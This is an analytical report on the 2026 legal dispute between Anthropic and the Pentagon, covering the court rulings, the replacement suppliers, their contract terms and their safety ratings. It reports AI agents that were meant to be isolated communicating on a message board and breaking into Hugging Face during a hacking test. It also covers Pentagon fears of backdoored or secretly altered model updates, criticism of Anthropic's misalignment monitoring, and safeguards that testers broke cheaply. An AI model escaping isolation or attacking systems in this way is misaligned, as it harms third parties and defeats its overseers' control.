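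Apple's dispute with the FBI was public from the start. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. The order relied on a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could weaken the security of other phones. Some of its engineers told reporters that they might quit rather than write the software.

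The government dropped the case in March after an outside party helped the FBI unlock the phone, which meant the FBI no longer needed to force Apple to help. No court settled whether Apple had to obey. When investigators had a valid legal order, Apple continued to give them data it could already access, as it had earlier in the San Bernardino investigation. It also kept selling its products to public agencies.

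### Leaving without punishment, staying under pressure

The pressured companies all continued to deal with the government, but they could not easily have done otherwise. Yahoo and Apple received orders because they held data or made phones that millions of people used. They could have avoided such orders only by giving up those businesses or by redesigning their products to have less to hand over. An AI company, by contrast, can usually avoid a dispute over a military contract by not signing one.

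The firms that left had more choice, and no official is known to have punished any of them for leaving. Weapons makers merged because the Pentagon bought less, small suppliers gave up because the paperwork cost too much, and Google left Maven because its employees objected. A change of owner can also end this work, as happened when Apple bought another Maven supplier. Qwest is the only technology firm that may have lost government business as punishment, and it soon won new government business.

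The record may leave out some cases of coercion, since the public did not learn until years later that Yahoo had fought the orders. Companies' decisions never to bid are even harder to find. In the known cases before 2026, firms started or stopped doing the work without being coerced, and coercion did not drive the targeted firms away from the government. These cases cannot show whether a firm with little government revenue would leave if the government attacked its commercial business, because the government had not openly tried that on a major American technology supplier.

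## What the court record of the Anthropic dispute shows

In February 2026, the government openly attacked the commercial business of Anthropic, an American technology supplier, and two courts have since ruled on its actions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation that only it had the power to review. The courts largely agree about what happened but disagree about why. Lin attributed the government's actions to Anthropic's public criticism of the government, while the appeals court attributed them to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Other suppliers have to guess which explanation is right to know what to avoid.

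### From a security clearance to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the district court. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That June, the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. The $200 million agreement followed in July, and in August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

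Much of this was relationship-specific investment, since a Top Secret clearance has no value to customers such as banks. The order does not include the cost to Anthropic. The Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" term only after Anthropic had made these investments, when the two sides were discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Asking for different terms on a new service is ordinary bargaining, but by February the Pentagon was also threatening Anthropic's existing work.

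From December 4 to March 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. These objections were mostly about how the models fail, so better models might one day resolve them. But Anthropic also said that giving up the two restrictions would betray its founding purpose, an objection that would remain however well the models performed in tests.

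The private emails stayed polite while the dispute became public. On January 9, Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memorandum, in which he used a heading to promise "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism." The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

When they met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He said nothing about the model being unsafe or insecure, according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

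Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during a six-month transition. Hegseth posted his order a little over an hour later. Several agencies began cutting off Claude that day, and by the following week the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders.

The formal paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page memo on March 2, and on March 3 Hegseth used it to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said, "I think we are very close here."

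### What each measure could reach

The government took four measures against Anthropic and threatened a fifth:

| Measure | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | All business between Anthropic and any company that sells to the military | The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
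| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Pentagon national security systems, including subcontracts | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Pentagon information systems, including contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| Defense Production Act (threat) | Would have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | The government did not use it |

Section 3252 is the narrower of the two supply chain laws. Congress created it in 2010, fearing that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. It applies when "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one that commands troops or forms part of a weapon. The secretary can then exclude a supplier from such systems, but cannot bar it from other agencies or make contractors stop using its products in unrelated work. Before excluding a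 supplier, he must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product to deny or disrupt its function. The head of an agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but can act first if national security urgently requires it. A supplier can challenge the decision only in the D.C. Circuit, which is why Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

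Hegseth's order to contractors had the widest commercial reach and the weakest legal basis. The government later argued that he could not have meant it literally, since he had no authority to issue it. Lin disagreed. The Pentagon chooses its own contractors, so it could enforce the order by quietly denying new contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. The government's lawyers also refused to accept an injunction against this part of the order. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon may obey an unlawful order rather than risk losing future contracts.

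Lin took the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. Using the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, which seems to contradict the designations. But a product can be both essential and risky, because a military that cannot easily do without Claude has more to fear from losing it.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon was crossing the company's red lines. He described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. An army that builds an AI model into its planning has to know that the model will work in a war, and a failure could do far more harm than a supplier's lost revenue.

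He had some grounds for worry besides Anthropic's refusal to drop the two restrictions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. This offered some flexibility, but a commander might have to wait for a supplier's permission during a battle.

An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the operation to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

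The appeals court majority relied on a stronger argument, which holds even if Anthropic has no secret off switch. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document of principles covering values such as privacy and political freedom. The company's views about proper use can therefore shape the model itself, and changing the contract does not remove them. The Pentagon could keep an old version that it trusts, but the majority said the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." In hold-up theory's terms, Anthropic has residual control over every future version.

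The argument also does not depend on Anthropic being dishonest, because a company with strong principles may be more likely than a cynical one to withhold its next model when it disapproves of a war.

The Pentagon also had a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of a technology company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, says that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The argument is weaker for secret surveillance, because voters cannot punish officials for something they do not know about.

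### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. Once the Pentagon or its contractor installs Claude, the company cannot change the model, shut it down or read users' prompts. Claude Gov has a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test on realistic tasks before approving it.

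The government offered the district court no evidence against this account. On March 17, Michael warned in a sworn declaration that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and focused instead on the possibility that Anthropic would secretly alter a future version of Claude.

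Lin replied that many technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. But before the punishment, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation an Anthropic executive had asked about. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job.

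The government also expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is a long time to rely on a company suspected of sabotage during a war. The Pentagon could reply that it needed time to replace Claude.

The evidence shows that Anthropic could not switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, but it is less reassuring about future versions. Testing an update can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations, and rejecting the update leaves the Pentagon with an aging model. Before the argument in May, the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic's best evidence was about the period after delivery, so it did little to answer the Pentagon's best argument, which was about what Anthropic could do before delivery.

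Distrust of future versions of Claude is a reason to stop buying them, but it does not explain why a housing agency had to stop using Claude or why a military contractor could not use it to answer customers' questions.

### Why the courts disagreed

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Judge Lin found evidence of this in the government's own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

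The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this, partly because she read a filing as a concession that yielding at the deadline would not have saved the company.

She also found that Hegseth had misused § 3252, which targets covert sabotage, not an open disagreement over a contract. He had skipped several required steps. His letters to Congress discussed no alternatives, and Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the risk assessment in place of the Pentagon's intelligence chief. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

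Lin thought the audience for this public example was presumably other AI companies and defense contractors. If she is right, the example was meant partly to influence the rest of the market.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied the 2018 law. They accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that it "manipulates" Claude by shaping what the model will do, and that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as Bot Mutiny reports. They also held that Hegseth could make a clean break without studying every contractor's use of Claude, and that the lack of advance notice did no harm because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and failed to change his mind.

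The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they interpret different laws. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Both courts could also be right about the motive. The government might have excluded Claude from the Pentagon because of the contract and imposed the wider bans because of Anthropic's criticism. But the two designations came on the same day and relied heavily on Michael's reasoning, so the government's motives for them are unlikely to have been entirely separate.

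Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate," which the law lists with words like "sabotage," meant deliberate and deceptive interference, and that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat." This would be a terms effect, and it could happen even if the government never threatened the replacement directly. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

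On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse predicts that the full court will take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, though that is a small sample. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

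### What it cost Anthropic

The best evidence of actual harm comes from the four weeks before March 26, when Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the § 3252 designation and the two February 27 orders. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor for its Food and Drug Administration work. A hundred or more business customers contacted Anthropic, expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt." Anthropic supplied this evidence and the government did not dispute it, but the customers who expressed worry did not necessarily leave.

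The largest figures are Anthropic's own forecasts. The company estimated billions in lost revenue and predicted that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. Anthropic had an interest in high estimates because it was asking a judge to block the measures. Lin noted that nobody had rebutted the forecasts, but the injunction prevented any test of them.

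The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company. In April, the D.C. Circuit had considered the harm less serious when it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active military conflict.

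The forecast of billions in losses assumed that civilian agencies and military contractors would also have to drop Anthropic altogether. The exclusion now in force covers only Pentagon work, so the forecast does not measure its cost. Anthropic may still lose some business outside the Pentagon, because a contractor may find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

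### What another supplier would infer

In the earlier model of entry, *p* is the probability that the government demands that a firm drop its restrictions, and *L* is what the firm loses by refusing.

For a firm whose existing Pentagon contract contains restrictions, *p* is now close to one, because Hegseth's memorandum applies to every AI contract. A new supplier faces the demand before it signs and can decline the contract. But accepting the term does not eliminate the risk of later demands, because the D.C. Circuit also took into account the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, and every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts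 as a risk.

The risk of refusing depends on how likely the government is to punish a refusal. Before 2026, an American company had little reason to expect punishment. The government had publicly designated only one company a supply chain risk, a Swiss firm with alleged Russian ties, according to the legal website Just Security. The Anthropic case shows that an American company can be punished, but one case is not enough to estimate how likely that is.

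Even a modest chance of punishment can matter if the demand is certain. In the earlier example, each firm earned a margin of 20 from government work. Refusing cost 10 if the government only ended the contract and 60 if it also attacked the firm's other business. If *q* is the chance of such an attack, the expected cost of refusing is:

L = 10 + 50q

When the strict firm saw a 50% chance of the demand, it stayed out only if *L* was above 40, which required *q* to be above 60%. If the firm is certain to face the demand after it enters, it stays out once *L* is above 20, which requires *q* to be above only 20%. The middle firm would then stay out too, because it would lose 30 by yielding, more than its whole margin. A demand that is certain to come can therefore turn what would have been a terms effect into a composition effect.

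The size of the penalty is also uncertain. If Lin's ruling stands and officials obey it, a firm that refuses risks losing its Pentagon business but should keep its other customers. A company that depends as little on government revenue as Anthropic does can tolerate that loss. If the firm expects officials to issue another sweeping order and leave the courts to rule on it afterward, *L* includes weeks of frightened customers and the cost of a long lawsuit.

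A supplier's best response also depends on which court was right about the Pentagon's motive. Yielding offers some protection if the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, but it may not help a firm that has already criticized the government.

Whichever court is right, suppliers have reason to keep quiet, since Lin found that the government punished speech and the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon broad power to exclude companies. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the appeals ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the public may never learn when a company drops a restriction or decides not to bid.

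## Which suppliers took over the Pentagon's AI work, and on what terms

While Anthropic and the government fought in court, the Pentagon found other suppliers. Until late February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the classified networks where the military does its most sensitive intelligence, weapons and combat work. By May 1, eight other companies had agreed to supply those networks, and all eight had reportedly accepted some form of the "any lawful use" term.

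### From one model to eight companies

In mid-February, while the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic, a senior official said there would "have to be an orderly replacement" if the department cut the company off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI was the first supplier ready to take over. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the Pentagon chose xAI in December 2025 to supply GenAI.mil, and that xAI had already promised models for classified work as part of that deal. On February 23, four days before Trump's ban, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had signed an agreement covering its model Grok and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

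That same day, a source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal," although the Pentagon had contacted it "with a new sense of urgency." OpenAI had a deal by the night of February 27. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

Google took two months longer to reach an agreement. It was still negotiating over safeguards in mid-April, according to the OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), and news of its agreement came out on April 28. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying Google was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies.

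On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Reflection. Oracle joined a few hours later. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies were still settling contract details, and the Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

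Only some of the eight companies on the Pentagon's list offered a substitute for Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that the list included infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers can run other firms' models. In June, the Pentagon was testing replacement models from only three companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

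### Moving the work off Claude

The Pentagon signed contracts with other suppliers faster than it replaced Anthropic's software. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in its attack on Iran the weekend after Trump announced his ban (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). The military was still using Anthropic's models at the end of April.

The Air Force Times reported that one contractor would have to rebuild parts of its software to replace Claude. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were using Claude to automate their work, and developers did not want to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In hold-up theory's terms, these were the Pentagon's own relationship-specific investments, and punishing the supplier destroyed part of their value. Some officials and contractors wondered whether to remove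 Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

On September 10, two weeks after the end of the six-month transition Trump had announced, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said contractors had switched the Maven Smart System "months ago," and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Vincent (2026) reported these remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

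Michael also wrote the memo that justified Anthropic's designation, so he had reason to describe the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, and did not say the new models were worse. In October, Toh and Mullins were still unsure whether the replacements were adequate.

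One reported exception to the ban is the National Security Agency's use of Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities. Michael said on May 1 that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

### What "any lawful use" allows

The term hardly matters for ordinary office work. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that people on unclassified systems want help with their slides and are "not going to be developing autonomous weapons." The term matters on classified systems because the law permits much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

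In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main limit is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Warren asked whether the department planned to change the directive. She also wrote that the Pentagon regularly buys commercial data containing Americans' personal information. A model could sort through such data far faster than human analysts.

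A supplier may also be unable to tell whether a use is lawful. The Just Security opinion article *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argues that this can depend on classified interpretations of the law, and that a company has no practical way to audit what happens inside classified systems.

The Pentagon complained that restrictions were vague too. A senior official told Axios in February that there was considerable gray area around "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" weapons. The official thought it unworkable to negotiate individual cases with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block something. A law at least has courts and government lawyers to interpret it, whereas Anthropic would have had a say in what its own restrictions meant.

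### The limits OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI published part of its contract, which lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes," the term that Anthropic refused. But OpenAI says the agreement also protects its three red lines on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions.

The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It forbids the Pentagon to use the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text cites Directive 3000.09 by its date when it discusses testing, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

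On March 2, after reaching their deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened its surveillance clause. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The added language bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them through purchased data. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

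The addition covers the kind of purchased data that worried Warren, but the word "intentionally" is still open to dispute because an agency can collect information about Americans while looking for someone else. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements with the eight companies allow such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance."

OpenAI relies on technical controls and its own staff as well as the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that the company controls and can update, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. The company argues that this arrangement protects its red lines better than Anthropic's contract did. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic had no such control over Claude after deployment.

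But a filter can miss a forbidden purpose, because a request to find patterns in a list of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. Running the models in the cloud means that a drone that has lost its connection can't use them, but a connected weapon could still send requests to a data center. The right to end the contract is useful only if OpenAI would dare to use it after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

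OpenAI's control over its filters is also hard to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over a system that checks the Pentagon's requests as they arrive, which gives it more direct power over a deployed model than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, in which case it objected to Anthropic's willingness to refuse rather than to suppliers' technical control in general.

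### What Google and xAI agreed to

Google's contract is not public, and most of what is known about it comes from press reports based on anonymous sources. It allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose," according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Tom's Hardware reported that the contract has wording against mass surveillance of Americans and against autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control," but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

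Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept control of its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

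Google still turns down some military projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The withdrawal kept its engineers from building one kind of weapon, but it does not restrict what the Pentagon does with a model Google has already supplied.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
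| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance | Wording against mass surveillance, but no veto | No limit reported |
| Autonomous weapons | Not where law or policy requires human control | Wording against use without human oversight, but no veto | No limit reported |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not reported |
| Source of the terms | Extracts published by OpenAI | Press reports | Press reports |

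Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress and the public almost nothing about the eight agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use." She requested the full contracts and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic in February. If it had, the dispute with Anthropic was about more than the content of the restrictions.

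She also asked whether the Pentagon had negotiated with any other AI company and failed to reach an agreement. A company that quietly walked away would be the best evidence that firms are leaving or staying out, but it would not appear on the announced list.

### How careful are the new suppliers?

A panel of seven experts grades AI companies on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the grades follow the American school system.

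| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment, including outside testing | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D |
| Framework last updated, as of June | April 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 | August 2025 |
| Limits on Pentagon use | Refused to drop two restrictions | Three red lines within "all lawful purposes" | Wording without a veto | None reported |
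| Incidents | Reported link to a strike on a school in Iran | Agents broke into another company's systems | Lawsuits over chatbot users' suicides | Antisemitic output and advice on committing murder |

Military use is one of the 37 indicators behind the overall grades, so those grades may partly reflect the dispute itself. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks avoid this problem. On risk assessment, OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic because it ran broader tests and worked more with outside evaluators. On safety frameworks, Anthropic scored one step above OpenAI and two above Google.

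xAI is much further behind. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Its framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but no procedure links crossing one to a decision about whether to release the model. In March, Warren asked Hegseth about xAI's access to classified networks, citing the outputs listed in the table.

In July, FAR.AI tested how well four models' safeguards resisted people seeking help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while testers broke those on xAI's and Google's for under $300 each.

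The loss in safety therefore depends on how the Pentagon divides the work. If OpenAI took over all of Claude's classified work, the supplier's overall score would drop from 2.66 to 2.28. If OpenAI, Google and xAI each took a third, the average would be:

(2.28 + 2.01 + 0.65)/3 ≈ 1.65

That is about a C−. If xAI took all the work, the score would fall to 0.65. These scores are only a rough guide, because a company's overall grade does not measure the danger of a particular military system. The Pentagon has not published each company's share of the work.

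The index does not rate the other five companies on the May 1 list. The omission may matter less for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle when they only host another company's model. It matters more for Reflection, which the Pentagon chose as a source of models.

### Reflection and downloadable models

Reflection had not publicly released any AI model when the Pentagon announced its agreement with the company, and still had not by the time of Warren's July letter, so outsiders had no model to test and no incident record to examine. Warren asked what criteria the Pentagon had used to select the company.

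Reflection plans to make models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, customers can download. A customer with enough computing power can then run the model on its own computers, where the supplier cannot see the requests, filter the answers or switch the model off. The customer can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests. The supplier can still put restrictions in the license, but it has to discover a violation before it can sue, and it is unlikely to discover one on a classified network.

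For the Pentagon, these are advantages. It worried that Anthropic could withhold Claude or change a future version, but a supplier cannot take back a downloaded model. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the buyer acquires most of the residual control along with the weights, though it still needs someone to build the next version. An agency can also inspect a downloaded model more closely and add safeguards, so the resulting system could be safe if the agency is careful.

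*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models behave very differently when they act as agents, and that models with downloadable weights did worst. This suggests that many such models need the extra care. The finding is about other companies' models, and Reflection's might do better.

### Doubts about Anthropic's own record

Anthropic ranks first in the index with only a C+. The panel criticized it for "questionable military engagements," including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. If he is right, the strike could have happened with both of Anthropic's restrictions in force, so keeping Claude in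 the Pentagon's systems would not have ruled out the harm that many people fear most from military AI.

In February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute. In November, more than 1,000 people, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, signed a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." They accused the company of warning about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. They judged Anthropic against a standard of safety, not against xAI or OpenAI, so a signatory could still think the Pentagon's new suppliers are worse.

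METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made a more detailed criticism in October. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This bears on the Pentagon's work because the D.C. Circuit majority was worried about what Anthropic might build into future versions of its models, and METR was concerned that Anthropic itself might not know what was in them.

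OpenAI's worst known failure came in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot." The index had stopped collecting evidence in June, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the incident.

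These criticisms narrow Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google, and a reasonable judge could rank OpenAI level with Anthropic on testing or below it on incidents. They barely narrow its lead over xAI, which had a failing grade and a less developed framework. The claim that less safety-minded firms replaced Anthropic is therefore well supported for xAI's share of the work, weaker for OpenAI's and Google's, and untested for Reflection's.

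### How much of the change came from coercion

The mix of suppliers changed greatly in classified work. Claude had been the only model on those networks, but by September it was doing perhaps a tenth of its former work, and other firms' models did the rest. The mix changed less across the Pentagon as a whole because OpenAI, Google and xAI were already suppliers. They gained a larger share and more sensitive work.

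Some of this work would have gone to other suppliers even without a dispute. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic," because the best model may change from month to month. If four suppliers had split the work equally, Claude would have kept a quarter of it.

The demand for looser terms explains much of the rest. Hegseth's January memorandum came seven weeks before he punished Anthropic, and by February 23 officials were insisting that Google and OpenAI also accept "all lawful purposes." If Anthropic had refused and the Pentagon had simply let the contract end, the company would still have lost its direct Pentagon work, but through hard bargaining rather than coercion.

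Punishment probably mattered most for subcontracts, because the designation barred contractors such as Palantir from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Without it, Palantir might have kept Claude for tasks that neither restriction affected. But the Pentagon could have required Palantir to use only models with "any lawful use" terms, so even this part of the shift may not have needed a punishment.

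The evidence that coercion changed the terms suppliers accepted is weaker. xAI accepted the broad terms before the punishment and does not seem to have asked for any limits. OpenAI signed hours after Trump's ban but got more control than Google did two months later. If fear of punishment had been the main influence, OpenAI should have been at least as willing as Google to give up its safeguards, since the threat was recent and no court had yet blocked any of the measures.

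Ordinary bargaining explains the difference between OpenAI's and Google's terms better than fear of punishment does. In late February, the Pentagon was about to lose the only model on its classified networks, so it had reason to accept OpenAI's conditions. By April it had agreements with both OpenAI and xAI, and Google had less to offer. Google might still have asked for more if it had not seen the government punish Anthropic. Google's safeguards were under discussion in mid-April, and by the end of the month it had agreed to adjust its filters on request, but nobody outside the negotiations knows why it agreed.

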